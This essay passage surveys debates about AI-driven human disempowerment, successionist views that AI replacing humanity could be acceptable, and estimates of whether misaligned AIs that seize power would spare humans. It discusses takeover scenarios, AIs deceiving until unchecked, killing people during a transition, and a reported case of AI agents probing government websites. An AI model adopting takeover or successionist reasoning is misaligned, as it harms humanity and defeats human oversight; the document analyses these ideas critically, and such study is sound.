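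These systems may fail to keep each other in check. If people lose their wages to AI, the state can tax the AI companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Influence between systems can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape public policy and popular attitudes.

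They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. For culture, they compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an immensely rich economy.

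Relative disempowerment is more directly relevant here because people could live through it in comfort. It doesn't have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Evidence that AI is doing more of the work or making more of the decisions doesn't show that people have no realistic way to regain influence.

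### Whether owners and voters could keep control

The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued to Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, that if humans own the AI systems, they also own the profits, so they wouldn't become economically disempowered in the sense of having less income. Legal scholars make a similar point about politics in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents. They expect successful AI corporations to accumulate resources, and suggest directing redistribution towards people who lose their jobs. For other kinds of disempowerment, they rely on people's continuing power to vote and to regulate AI.

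Both replies have some force during the transition, when most wealth and all votes still belong to humans. Later, they depend on courts and officials continuing to respect property and elections when owners and voters have nothing else to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models that situation and finds that the gains from trading with humans fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. Institutions can still protect a weak party by making conflict harmful to a strong one, but only while the harm is large compared with what the AI can produce. If the law still binds AI after humans have lost all leverage, something must be enforcing it, and people need to know whether that enforcer is on their side.

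The same paper illustrates the danger with a biological example. Mitochondria began as separate organisms, and cells have kept them in a very unequal partnership. But one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's essential job. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of dependence. It finds that AI systems that need humans to restore them after failures can evolve to benefit humans, if humans preferentially restore the helpful ones. This works less well as AI becomes more autonomous, so it is best to set up such arrangements early.

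Other critics doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of it either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power over everyone else. It makes a partial exception for AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does roughly what its developer wants, it can serve a company or a government that has stopped serving the public. AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection would presumably prevent the problem, but that is a far more demanding goal.

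The point about power concentration matters for choosing what to work on, since laws against a coup differ from measures to protect wages or elections. It is less comforting for most people, who would still have permanently lost their say even if a few other humans kept theirs. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review, treats all this as a second phase that begins after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. It also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

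The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the ways societies notice a threat and fight back. People act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off strikes, new political movements or serious conflict well before AI could take over. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

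This is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which humanity becomes irrelevant without resisting, but it doesn't show whether resistance would succeed. Resistance is likely to work best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so much depends on whether people become alarmed early enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance, and predicts that companies and states that benefit from AI will use their growing influence against it. Jedlička's examples show that such plans can meet opposition and sometimes change because of it, but in all of them human cooperation was still necessary.

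### Competition as the source of human values

At the December 2025 workshop, Beren Millidge challenged the assumption that competition works against human values. He was responding partly to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which competition among many agents eliminates everything that doesn't help them compete. The worry for AI is that competition would turn trillions of rival systems into the same mindless maximiser of resources.

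Millidge's first counterexample is plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Limited energy also prevents any organism from being best at everything.

His second counterexample is humanity. People evolved under harsh competition, which gave them kindness, friendship and love because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity helps them find better ways to live. Many other animals have similar drives. Moral ideas such as honour and justice, and political ideas such as liberalism, allow cooperation among much larger groups. AI systems that face the same problems might arrive at something similar.

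He says this requires the agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperating, the ability to communicate and remember who cheated, and limits on their ability to calculate. Humans follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could do so might cooperate for centuries without holding any value we would recognise, then betray its partner as soon as betrayal became advantageous. AI systems might also merge, or read each other's thoughts so well that cheating became impossible and the values that exist to prevent it faded away.

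Equal power is the condition that matters most for humans, as a simple repeated game illustrates. Suppose each player gets 3 points for every round of cooperation. A player who cheats gets 5 points once, after which the other refuses to cooperate and both get 1 point a round. The cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is a bad idea if the game is likely to last long. Now suppose one player is so strong that she still gets 3 points a round when the other refuses to cooperate. She then gains 2 points by cheating and loses nothing, however long the game lasts.

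Several people who commented on Millidge's talk objected that AI systems might develop trust, play and affection among themselves and leave humans out. One pointed to how humans have treated other animals. Another said it is useful that corporations can build reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with only corporations in it would be dead.

Another objection is that an AI that cooperates only because cooperation is useful could drop its friends as easily as people drop one appointment calendar for a better one. A real friend cares about the friendship for its own sake. Evolution gave humans such feelings because it couldn't reprogram them for each new situation, but a sufficiently clever AI could work out when to act friendly without having the feelings. In the same discussion, someone defending the talk conceded that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness and that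 a cooperative outcome doesn't have to involve humans.

Millidge's argument refutes the claim that competition must destroy everything people value, but it gives much less reason to expect those values to survive. Humans could only be discussing this if competition had produced beings like them, so we can't infer from their existence how often that happens. His practical hope is more promising. If most AI systems have values that overlap with ours, they can unite against the occasional power-maximiser, which would then have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

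### Whether a competitive world would be worthless

Even if power-maximisers did win, the result might be less bleak than the word "locust" suggests. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. That world might also be as varied as a rainforest, with new strategies appearing all the time, and so avoid the endless repetition that makes a universe of paperclips so unappealing.

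He is less hopeful about other goods. He doubts the view, held by some people, that beauty follows from efficient design, since missiles aren't especially beautiful and he rates factories only as okay. Powerful agents would have reasons to cooperate with each other but few reasons to be kind to the weak. They might also keep fighting wars. He suggests thinking of such a future as something like wild nature, which people already disagree about. Someone who cares mainly about humans would have lost nearly everything, whether or not these agents had moral worth as humanity's successors.

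An audience member asked why competition shouldn't reward goodness, as markets do when companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Two AI systems could trade staples and paperclips with each other indefinitely, and the market would satisfy every customer even though none were human. Kulveit and colleagues see the same weakness in the present economy, which serves people well largely because they can pay.

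Carlsmith concludes that unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures would probably require people to prevent or limit it, at least when it involves power-maximisers.

### The price of restraint

The least alarming way to limit competition would be for competitors to hold back voluntarily, and AI companies had an early chance to try this in 2026. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match that commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't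 necessary.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump described it as morally binding. Individual companies also stopped some work that month. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed government websites. So a company may hold back when its own systems behave in alarming ways, and rivals may agree to outside audits. But none of these commitments set a shared limit on how fast companies could develop AI, which is what restraining a race requires. The leaders of these companies also mostly said they wanted the same thing. A rival that valued growth for its own sake would not have signed, or would have signed and carried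 on.

Stopping such a rival would take much stronger measures. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with power-maximising values, and enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military power. Someone would have to foresee dangerous competitors and suppress them before they grew. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

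A central authority that restrains competition might turn out to be tyrannical or just incompetent. People who argue for more central control tend to imagine the version they want and then get a different one. Even a well-meaning authority could behave like an old guild, keeping out newcomers and ending experiment and discovery. It would also have to last, which raises the problem of lock-in. And it might fail to restrain competition, which also goes on inside governments, companies and perhaps individual minds. Officials or departments that seek power for themselves can still win out over those that don't.

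Someone in the audience remarked that targeted limits on competition sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. Carlsmith more or less agreed, and said that the true answer is sometimes boring and that people need the right mix of central control and freedom. He doesn't claim to know what that mix is. Another questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith said it would probably lose or get drawn into an arms race, although he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens close enough to meet.

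## The view that worthy successors would make the loss acceptable

Limiting competition justifies large sacrifices only if whatever would otherwise replace humanity is worse than humanity. Some people who build or write about AI think the replacement could be better. They would accept humans losing their leading role, and a few would accept humans disappearing, if the minds that came next were good enough.

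The dispute over this view goes back at least to 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) with that exchange. The view has since gained an organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls its supporters "AI successionists" and describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Daniel Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the article.

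In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a journalist who covers the industry says the motives she found include the hope of building a worthy successor, optimism about humanity, and fear of a "permanent underclass". She does not measure how common the successor view is.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

Successionists may claim that AI will inevitably take over from humans, that it is permissible to let this happen, or that the result would be good. Each claim can be true without the others. Even if everyone now alive is bound to die, that doesn't make death good, and an inevitable AI takeover could likewise be bad. Someone may also think that a world of kind and brilliant machines would be better than this one, yet deny that any company has the right to bring it about.

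Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, thinks succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will take over.

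The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superhuman AI is far from inevitable. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips it needs, so governments could track and cap the computing power that goes into AI systems, partly through limits built into the chips. Countries would have to agree on this cap, as they have agreed to limit some weapons, but they wouldn't have to agree on how to run the world. So succession isn't inevitable just because humanity has no unified point of view, though Sutton is right that it has none. His case is stronger over centuries, because a limit has to hold every year and a single lapse could end it. Even then, a long delay might change what kind of successor people built and how well they understood it.

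Sutton also thinks people should be proud of what they are starting. In his account, the universe has gone from dust to stars and planets, then to life, and is now entering an age of design. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects designers to understand the minds they build and change them deliberately. Current AI doesn't fit this description well. As Aguirre explains, developers train these systems by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, and can't read the result much better than they could read thoughts by looking inside a brain.

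Sutton is less clear about whether people may let succession happen. He told Patel that humans should avoid feeling entitled to a good future just because they were here first, and that it is rather aggressive to insist on one's own vision for everyone. But he also wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, since people can't meaningfully consent to something they can't refuse. In another interview, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

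Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, so kinship alone is no reason to be comfortable handing over power. Parents can let their children choose a career and still teach them to be honest.

### Descendants with different values

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, bases his argument on kinship. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape her own behaviour and that of her descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AI to share the human world, so they are giving it tendencies such as laughter, friendship, music, law and curiosity, and AI systems will tend to pass these on to the systems they build. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they seem strange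 would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

He compares people who fear AI to someone who would forbid space travel because space is bigger than Earth, so people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. He thinks it may make sense to take a side once there are two rival populations, but that it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant in general before anyone has left.

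Hanson adds that future humans were never going to share our values either. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He says this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People might then live alongside descendants as foreign to them as we would be to someone from the year 1026. Hanson says older minds could hope to retire and live off their investments, but that nothing guarantees it, with or without AI.

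Natural selection can explain why people prefer some things, but it doesn't determine what they should prefer. A couple who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's standard, but they may not have made a mistake. Hanson's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. He expects AIs to inherit love, art and curiosity, but he also expects descendants' values to change almost without limit. If AIs reliably inherit such traits, they may turn out fairly well by present standards, but if they don't, calling them descendants gives us no reason to expect anything good from them.

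In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz retells an exchange in which Katja Grace challenges Hanson on how much human values change. She suggests that people have kept core values, such as experiencing happiness, while the means to them have changed. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. Grace also suggests that biology limits what humans can value, whereas an AI could value anything.

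Carlsmith finds Hanson's account of AI underargued. Companies will train AI to fit into human jobs, but AI could fit in without having humanlike values, just as a con artist may fit in perfectly at a bank. Hanson also relies on laws and social incentives to restrain AI, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still work once AI systems held most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on a different point, arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't see themselves as a team, and that AIs may not either. That would make a united attack on humans less likely, though humans could still lose out in conflicts between AIs.

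### What a successor would need

Faggella doesn't think every powerful AI would be a worthy successor. In the notes to *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast series on the subject, he says he is looking for minds that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal, in cruder words, that creatures with opposable thumbs won't be the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe. Even if he is right, that leaves open what would make a mind deserving.

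Alexander compares two stories about the future. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble clever humans with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully with people for a while, then settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics, build monuments and make art that no human could understand. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could accept the first future and would regard the second as a catastrophe. He expects something in between, so he asks which features would make such a future acceptable.

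Consciousness matters most to him, and he says its permanent disappearance might be a total loss. Anything clever enough to outcompete humans might be conscious, but consciousness might also depend on a few particular ways of processing information. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI has nothing like them. He also wants successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but a group of them might work more like a hive mind than a nation.

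AI successors would keep some curiosity, since even an AI whose only goal is making paperclips has reasons to study physics, though it has no similar reason to care about philosophy. Art may come largely from people's drive to show off to one another, and music may be an accident of how human brains developed. An AI with a different social life and a different brain might have neither, and ruthless training for a single goal could remove both.

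Suppose, for illustration, that consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity each have an 80% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all four survive is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. It is higher if the traits tend to occur together, perhaps because AI learns all of them from human culture. Someone who would be satisfied with a conscious, curious successor that made no art can leave art out of the calculation.

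Alexander doubts that humans will merge with AI by default, although Sutton's prediction allows for it and it might seem to avoid the problem. Surgeons could similarly put swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that. Merging with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer belong to the same person. The human part would also soon hold the AI back. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

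In 2018, Paul Christiano asked when an AI that isn't aligned with humans would still be morally valuable. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* notes his remark that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. Christiano disagreed because he thought AI could as easily resemble the corporations people create as the children they raise. He thought an AI's preferences mattered far more than its experiences. If an AI wanted to make some object that happened to be conscious, the result would probably have little moral value because nobody would be trying to make the object's experiences good.

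He did think a good successor was possible without alignment, and imagined a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation. People outside could test whether its members treated others well, and hand over power only if they did. One reader objected that such a civilisation would be worth trusting only because, at some level, its values matched ours. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people may underrate unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser and assume its preferences will be more or less random.

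### Whether AI would care about strange minds

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, would be glad to see the future full of strange minds having their own kind of fun, but he worries that AI won't want this. In one of his parables, humans in space meet drones that serve a sentient ant queen. The drones say they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade because the humans are too strong. The humans ask if all sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the drones reply that this is a human trait. Openness to alien minds is a value that only some minds have. People who expect any intelligent successor to be broad-minded are assuming that it will share one of the more generous human values.

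Complexity wouldn't be enough either. Soares describes an AI that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, with nobody there to watch.

In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main reason to expect any feature of minds in the distant future is that someone powerful wants it there. They guess that superintelligence won't need consciousness, just as Deep Blue played chess well without pleasure or pain. The chess example isn't enough to show this, since a superintelligence, unlike Deep Blue, might have to reflect on itself, and they acknowledge that they can't be confident. If they had to give a number, they would put the chance that superintelligence cares about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still.

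People who hold this view would not be satisfied with successors that were merely happy. An AI that kept happiness as its only human value might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all having the same experience forever. Supporters of the view would call that a tragedy compared with a future of people who care about one another and lead full, varied lives. But humans disagree about this, and Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best possible experience. So even a successor that perfectly carried out some people's ideals might strike others as a disaster.

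### A claim not to be replaced

None of this addresses the people whom a successor would replace. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Larry Page would want humans to fight back. He doesn't think this would be prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. In his view, people have rights to life, liberty and property, whatever the merits of the newcomers. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't use force.

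In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers views on which a successor might matter even more than humans do. If moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure, a being that could feel vastly more pleasure might count for more. If it depends on reason, the same could be true of a being with far greater powers of reason. But greater importance doesn't obviously permit killing others to make room. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it from extinction. They consider a successor only for when something like an incurable virus is about to wipe out humanity, so that it could carry on what was valuable about humans.

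Rights against violence don't cover every case. Humans might die out peacefully over a few centuries because most people preferred AI companions to families, as in one version of Alexander's optimistic story. Nobody would have killed anyone, but people who wanted humanity to continue would have lost something they never agreed to give up.

Aguirre's proposal is better suited to that case, because he cares about both violence and who makes the decision. He warns that AI combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence would be a "replacement species". It might treat people well, but the future would belong to it. He wants governments to prevent such AI and encourage powerful tools that lack this combination. He accepts that people might one day choose to build something more like a wise benefactor, but only once they know how to do so safely, and he thinks humanity as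 a whole should make the choice.

Aguirre doesn't explain in detail how humanity would decide, and a vote would still leave a minority living with an irreversible result. Keeping AI as a tool could also be wrong if the tools had moral standing. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI that deserves moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating it and being endangered by it. Aguirre's restrictions reduce this problem only if they also prevent people from creating such AI.

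### Between control and surrender

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith is uneasy with both sides. He told a Stanford class in 2024 that much thinking about AI risk begins with what he calls deep atheism, the view that no god makes sure the universe turns out well and that intelligence doesn't make agents good. On this view, a chess program will never start helping the meek, however much it improves. Someone who trusts neither nature nor intelligence will want to control the future herself, and Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning would lead an AI to seek control too.

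Carlsmith tests this distrust by applying it to other humans. If small differences in values ruin a future once a superintelligence pursues them to the limit, then other people's values may be nearly as dangerous as an AI's. Even a person's own values may change when she reads a book or falls in love. Carried far enough, the argument implies that only she, with the values she has now, is fit to rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't attribute that conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He takes the argument as a reason to be wary of judging people or AIs by what they would do as dictators of the universe.

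Hanson's case for tolerating our descendants' different values also has problems. He observes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad to have the values it has, including one that wants to maximise suffering. A more useful question is whether the Greeks would be glad of our values if they understood everything. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery is wrong and thank us for abolishing it. Hanson can't easily say this, because he denies that reason has driven much of the change in values. If our descendants' values would still horrify us after full reflection, that seems a reason for more control over how values change.

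Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort about shaping other minds. He thinks people may fear a neighbour who likes murder without hating everyone who is different, and that tolerance does not require accepting everything. The title of *Joe Carlsmith*, his episode of Faggella's series, gives his answer as a wiser civilisation that uses AI. The successor would then be something people could grow into instead of a machine to which they hand over the world. A reader of the essays agreed with much of his argument but objected, fairly, that no workable plan of this kind exists. His advice still has one practical implication, which is to avoid situations where a single agent's values decide everything.

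### Facts, and loyalty to one's own kind

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the successors would be conscious. If any mind able to outcompete humans would be conscious, there is much less reason to fear a universe without experience. But if consciousness depends on something particular to brains, a successor could talk movingly about its inner life without having one. An AI's statements about itself are weak evidence of consciousness, because it has learned from what humans say about themselves.

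People would also need to know whether an AI that behaves kindly in a human job would stay kind once nobody could stop it, and whether it would care about other minds. Experiments can gradually give it more power, but they can't fully reproduce a situation in which nobody can remove it. If the answers were good, Soares would welcome these minds, and he and Faggella would disagree mainly about how humans should fare. Bad answers would mean that the successors fail Faggella's own standard.

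Others may believe that a successor would be conscious, kind and far happier than humans, and still object because they want humanity to continue, just as a father wouldn't exchange his daughter for a cleverer child. Such loyalty isn't irrational, but it has limits. A father may put his daughter first, but that doesn't entitle him to harm other people's children. Similarly, loyalty to humans might justify keeping a secure place for them, but not claiming every galaxy. Who counts as family is also open to question. Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified, though he told Patel he found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

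## The view that humans could keep a small, safe share

Humanity might need only a very small part of the reachable universe to live securely. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach roughly four billion galaxies, and humans so far occupy one planet. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that if AI development stays on its present course and soon produces AGI, AIs will probably take nearly all of this and leave humans a tiny share. People could live extremely well on that share, but they would be permanently disempowered, with no say over most of the future.

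### Why keeping humans alive might be cheap

Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat, milk and eggs cheaply. Nesov observes that a technologically mature superintelligence would want nothing like this from humans, so it would have no practical reason to mistreat them. Treating them well would take it little effort, because it would already know how to provide medicine, safety and good administration. Matter and energy would be its only real constraints, so once it had set some aside for humans, it could make their lives about as good as those resources allow.

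The AIs would still need a reason to set anything aside for humans. Nesov thinks humans would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might give AIs a similar minimal concern for humans. He treats this concern as a premise and says the argument fails without it. The AIs would also have to stop their own values, and those of their distant descendants, from drifting.

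Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates how much AIs would lose by keeping humans alive. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, which would kill everyone as a by-product. Keeping people alive would slow this industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. During a delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach, but Nesov puts the loss at about one galaxy every few years. A month's delay would then lose a few hundredths of a galaxy, on average, out of four billion. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of all resources, or perhaps a trillionth if the AIs kept people only as digital copies. Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, likewise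 guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

AIs might not leave humans a small share even if doing so took very little of their resources. One of Nesov's readers recalled Yudkowsky's analogy between sunlight and a billionaire's fortune. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a four-billion-dollar fortune is two dollars, yet billionaires don't give two dollars to everyone who wants it. Nesov replied that billionaires can't afford to meet every such request, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case. Another reader pointed out that people do spend something on endangered species and historical relics. A third thought the balance very fragile, since AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power.

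Nesov said he expected this outcome when asked. He gave perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, 20% for extinction, and 1% for a future that AIs warp against people's considered wishes. If these outcomes don't overlap, that leaves about 77% for humanity keeping a small but comfortable share.

### What would be lost

In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), Nesov notes that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of life from Earth. Leaving humanity only the Solar System fits that description, even if people live there in comfort for centuries. People who ask one another for their probability of "doom" often don't count this outcome, so someone can report a low probability while expecting an existential catastrophe.

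Nesov also describes losses that the inhabitants would eventually notice. Some of them might want to grow into minds as capable as the strongest AIs, but thinking takes matter, and only a limited amount fits around one star. After the stars have gone out, a civilisation with few resources would also have to shrink or stop sooner than one with many.

Nesov thinks humanity could avoid the loss by waiting. If people took a thousand years to prepare, and a galaxy slipped out of reach every three years, they would lose about 330 galaxies, which is less than one part in ten million. Something else might destroy humanity during those thousand years, but Nesov answers that nearly all such dangers are man-made, and that a world able to agree on a lasting pause could probably deal with them too. He finds it harder to dismiss the interests of people now alive, who would die while waiting. He suggests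 they could have their brains frozen in the hope of being revived later, though one reader doubted that the revived person would be the same person.

### The dangerous years before AI dominates

The argument that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources applies to AIs that have already won. Before then, killing people might help an AI to win or keep its power, and an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans would not hold back for their sake. Nesov therefore places both the risk of extinction and the chance of a larger share for humans in the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

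He thinks that period could last decades. The first AGIs may be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, although they could think faster, copy themselves, and combine what the copies learn. They would also face an alignment problem, because a superintelligence might not share their values. Influential AGIs might therefore enforce a pause on building one, and humans and AGIs could come into conflict during the pause. A reader thought such a pause unlikely and expected any real AGI to press ahead, since it might not prefer its current values to those of a smarter successor.

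If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or might never act on such a minor priority. Several AIs might also be racing one another, and any that spared humans would lose a substantial share. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and a small chance that AIs actively want to harm people, he estimates that such a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction, and he expects it to kill about half of the people then alive. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

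Others draw different conclusions from the same considerations. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back rather than wait for industry to overrun them. One of Greenblatt's readers gave at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little.

Humanity could also survive without the people now alive. Nesov acknowledges that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, when humans would no longer be in its way.

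### Caring slightly about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book. Their reply is "Not in the way that matters." They doubt that an AI would develop a preference from every idea it encounters in training, a tendency that seems to them like a human quirk. Even if an AI had billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spent a billionth of the universe on that one, they expect the result would still be bad.

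One reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably, given enough power, still change the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Their other reason is that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might count all animals nearly equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

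The two sides are making different assumptions about how preferences combine. Nesov and Greenblatt picture something like a household budget, in which a small concern gets a small sum and the larger concerns leave it alone. That picture requires the AI's other goals to become less pressing as it gets richer, or the AI to have a separate reluctance to harm those who already exist. To see why, suppose an AI gives a fraction h of its resources to humans and puts a tiny weight w on their welfare. If each goal matters less the more it already has, one could write the AI's overall satisfaction as

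(1 − w) × ln(1 − h) + w × ln(h)

This is highest when h = w, so an AI with a billionth of its concern on humans gives them a billionth of its resources, however rich it becomes. If every extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, the formula becomes

(1 − w) × (1 − h) + w × h

For any w below one half, the best choice is then h = 0. The AI does care about humans, but it places more value on using each galaxy for something else.

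In a third pattern, the AI is reluctant to kill people. One of Greenblatt's readers illustrated this with an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But it would never give them a star beyond what they needed, because it would lose 990 points by doing so. The same reader gave only about a 1% chance that training would produce preferences like these. He thought that getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would take so much successful alignment work that there would probably have been no takeover.

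Yudkowsky and Soares's main complaint applies to all three patterns, since each assumes that the AI cares about the right thing. A natural reply is that someone who wants to help another creature, and sees that it hates the help, will usually try something else. This answers the crudest cases, such as editing people who object, but it works less well when people ask for each step and regret the result. It also isn't enough that kindness to humans would take few resources, because a paradise for nematodes would take few too. So the argument gives a decent reason to expect that some humans might survive a takeover, but much less reason to expect that they would live as well as Nesov hopes.

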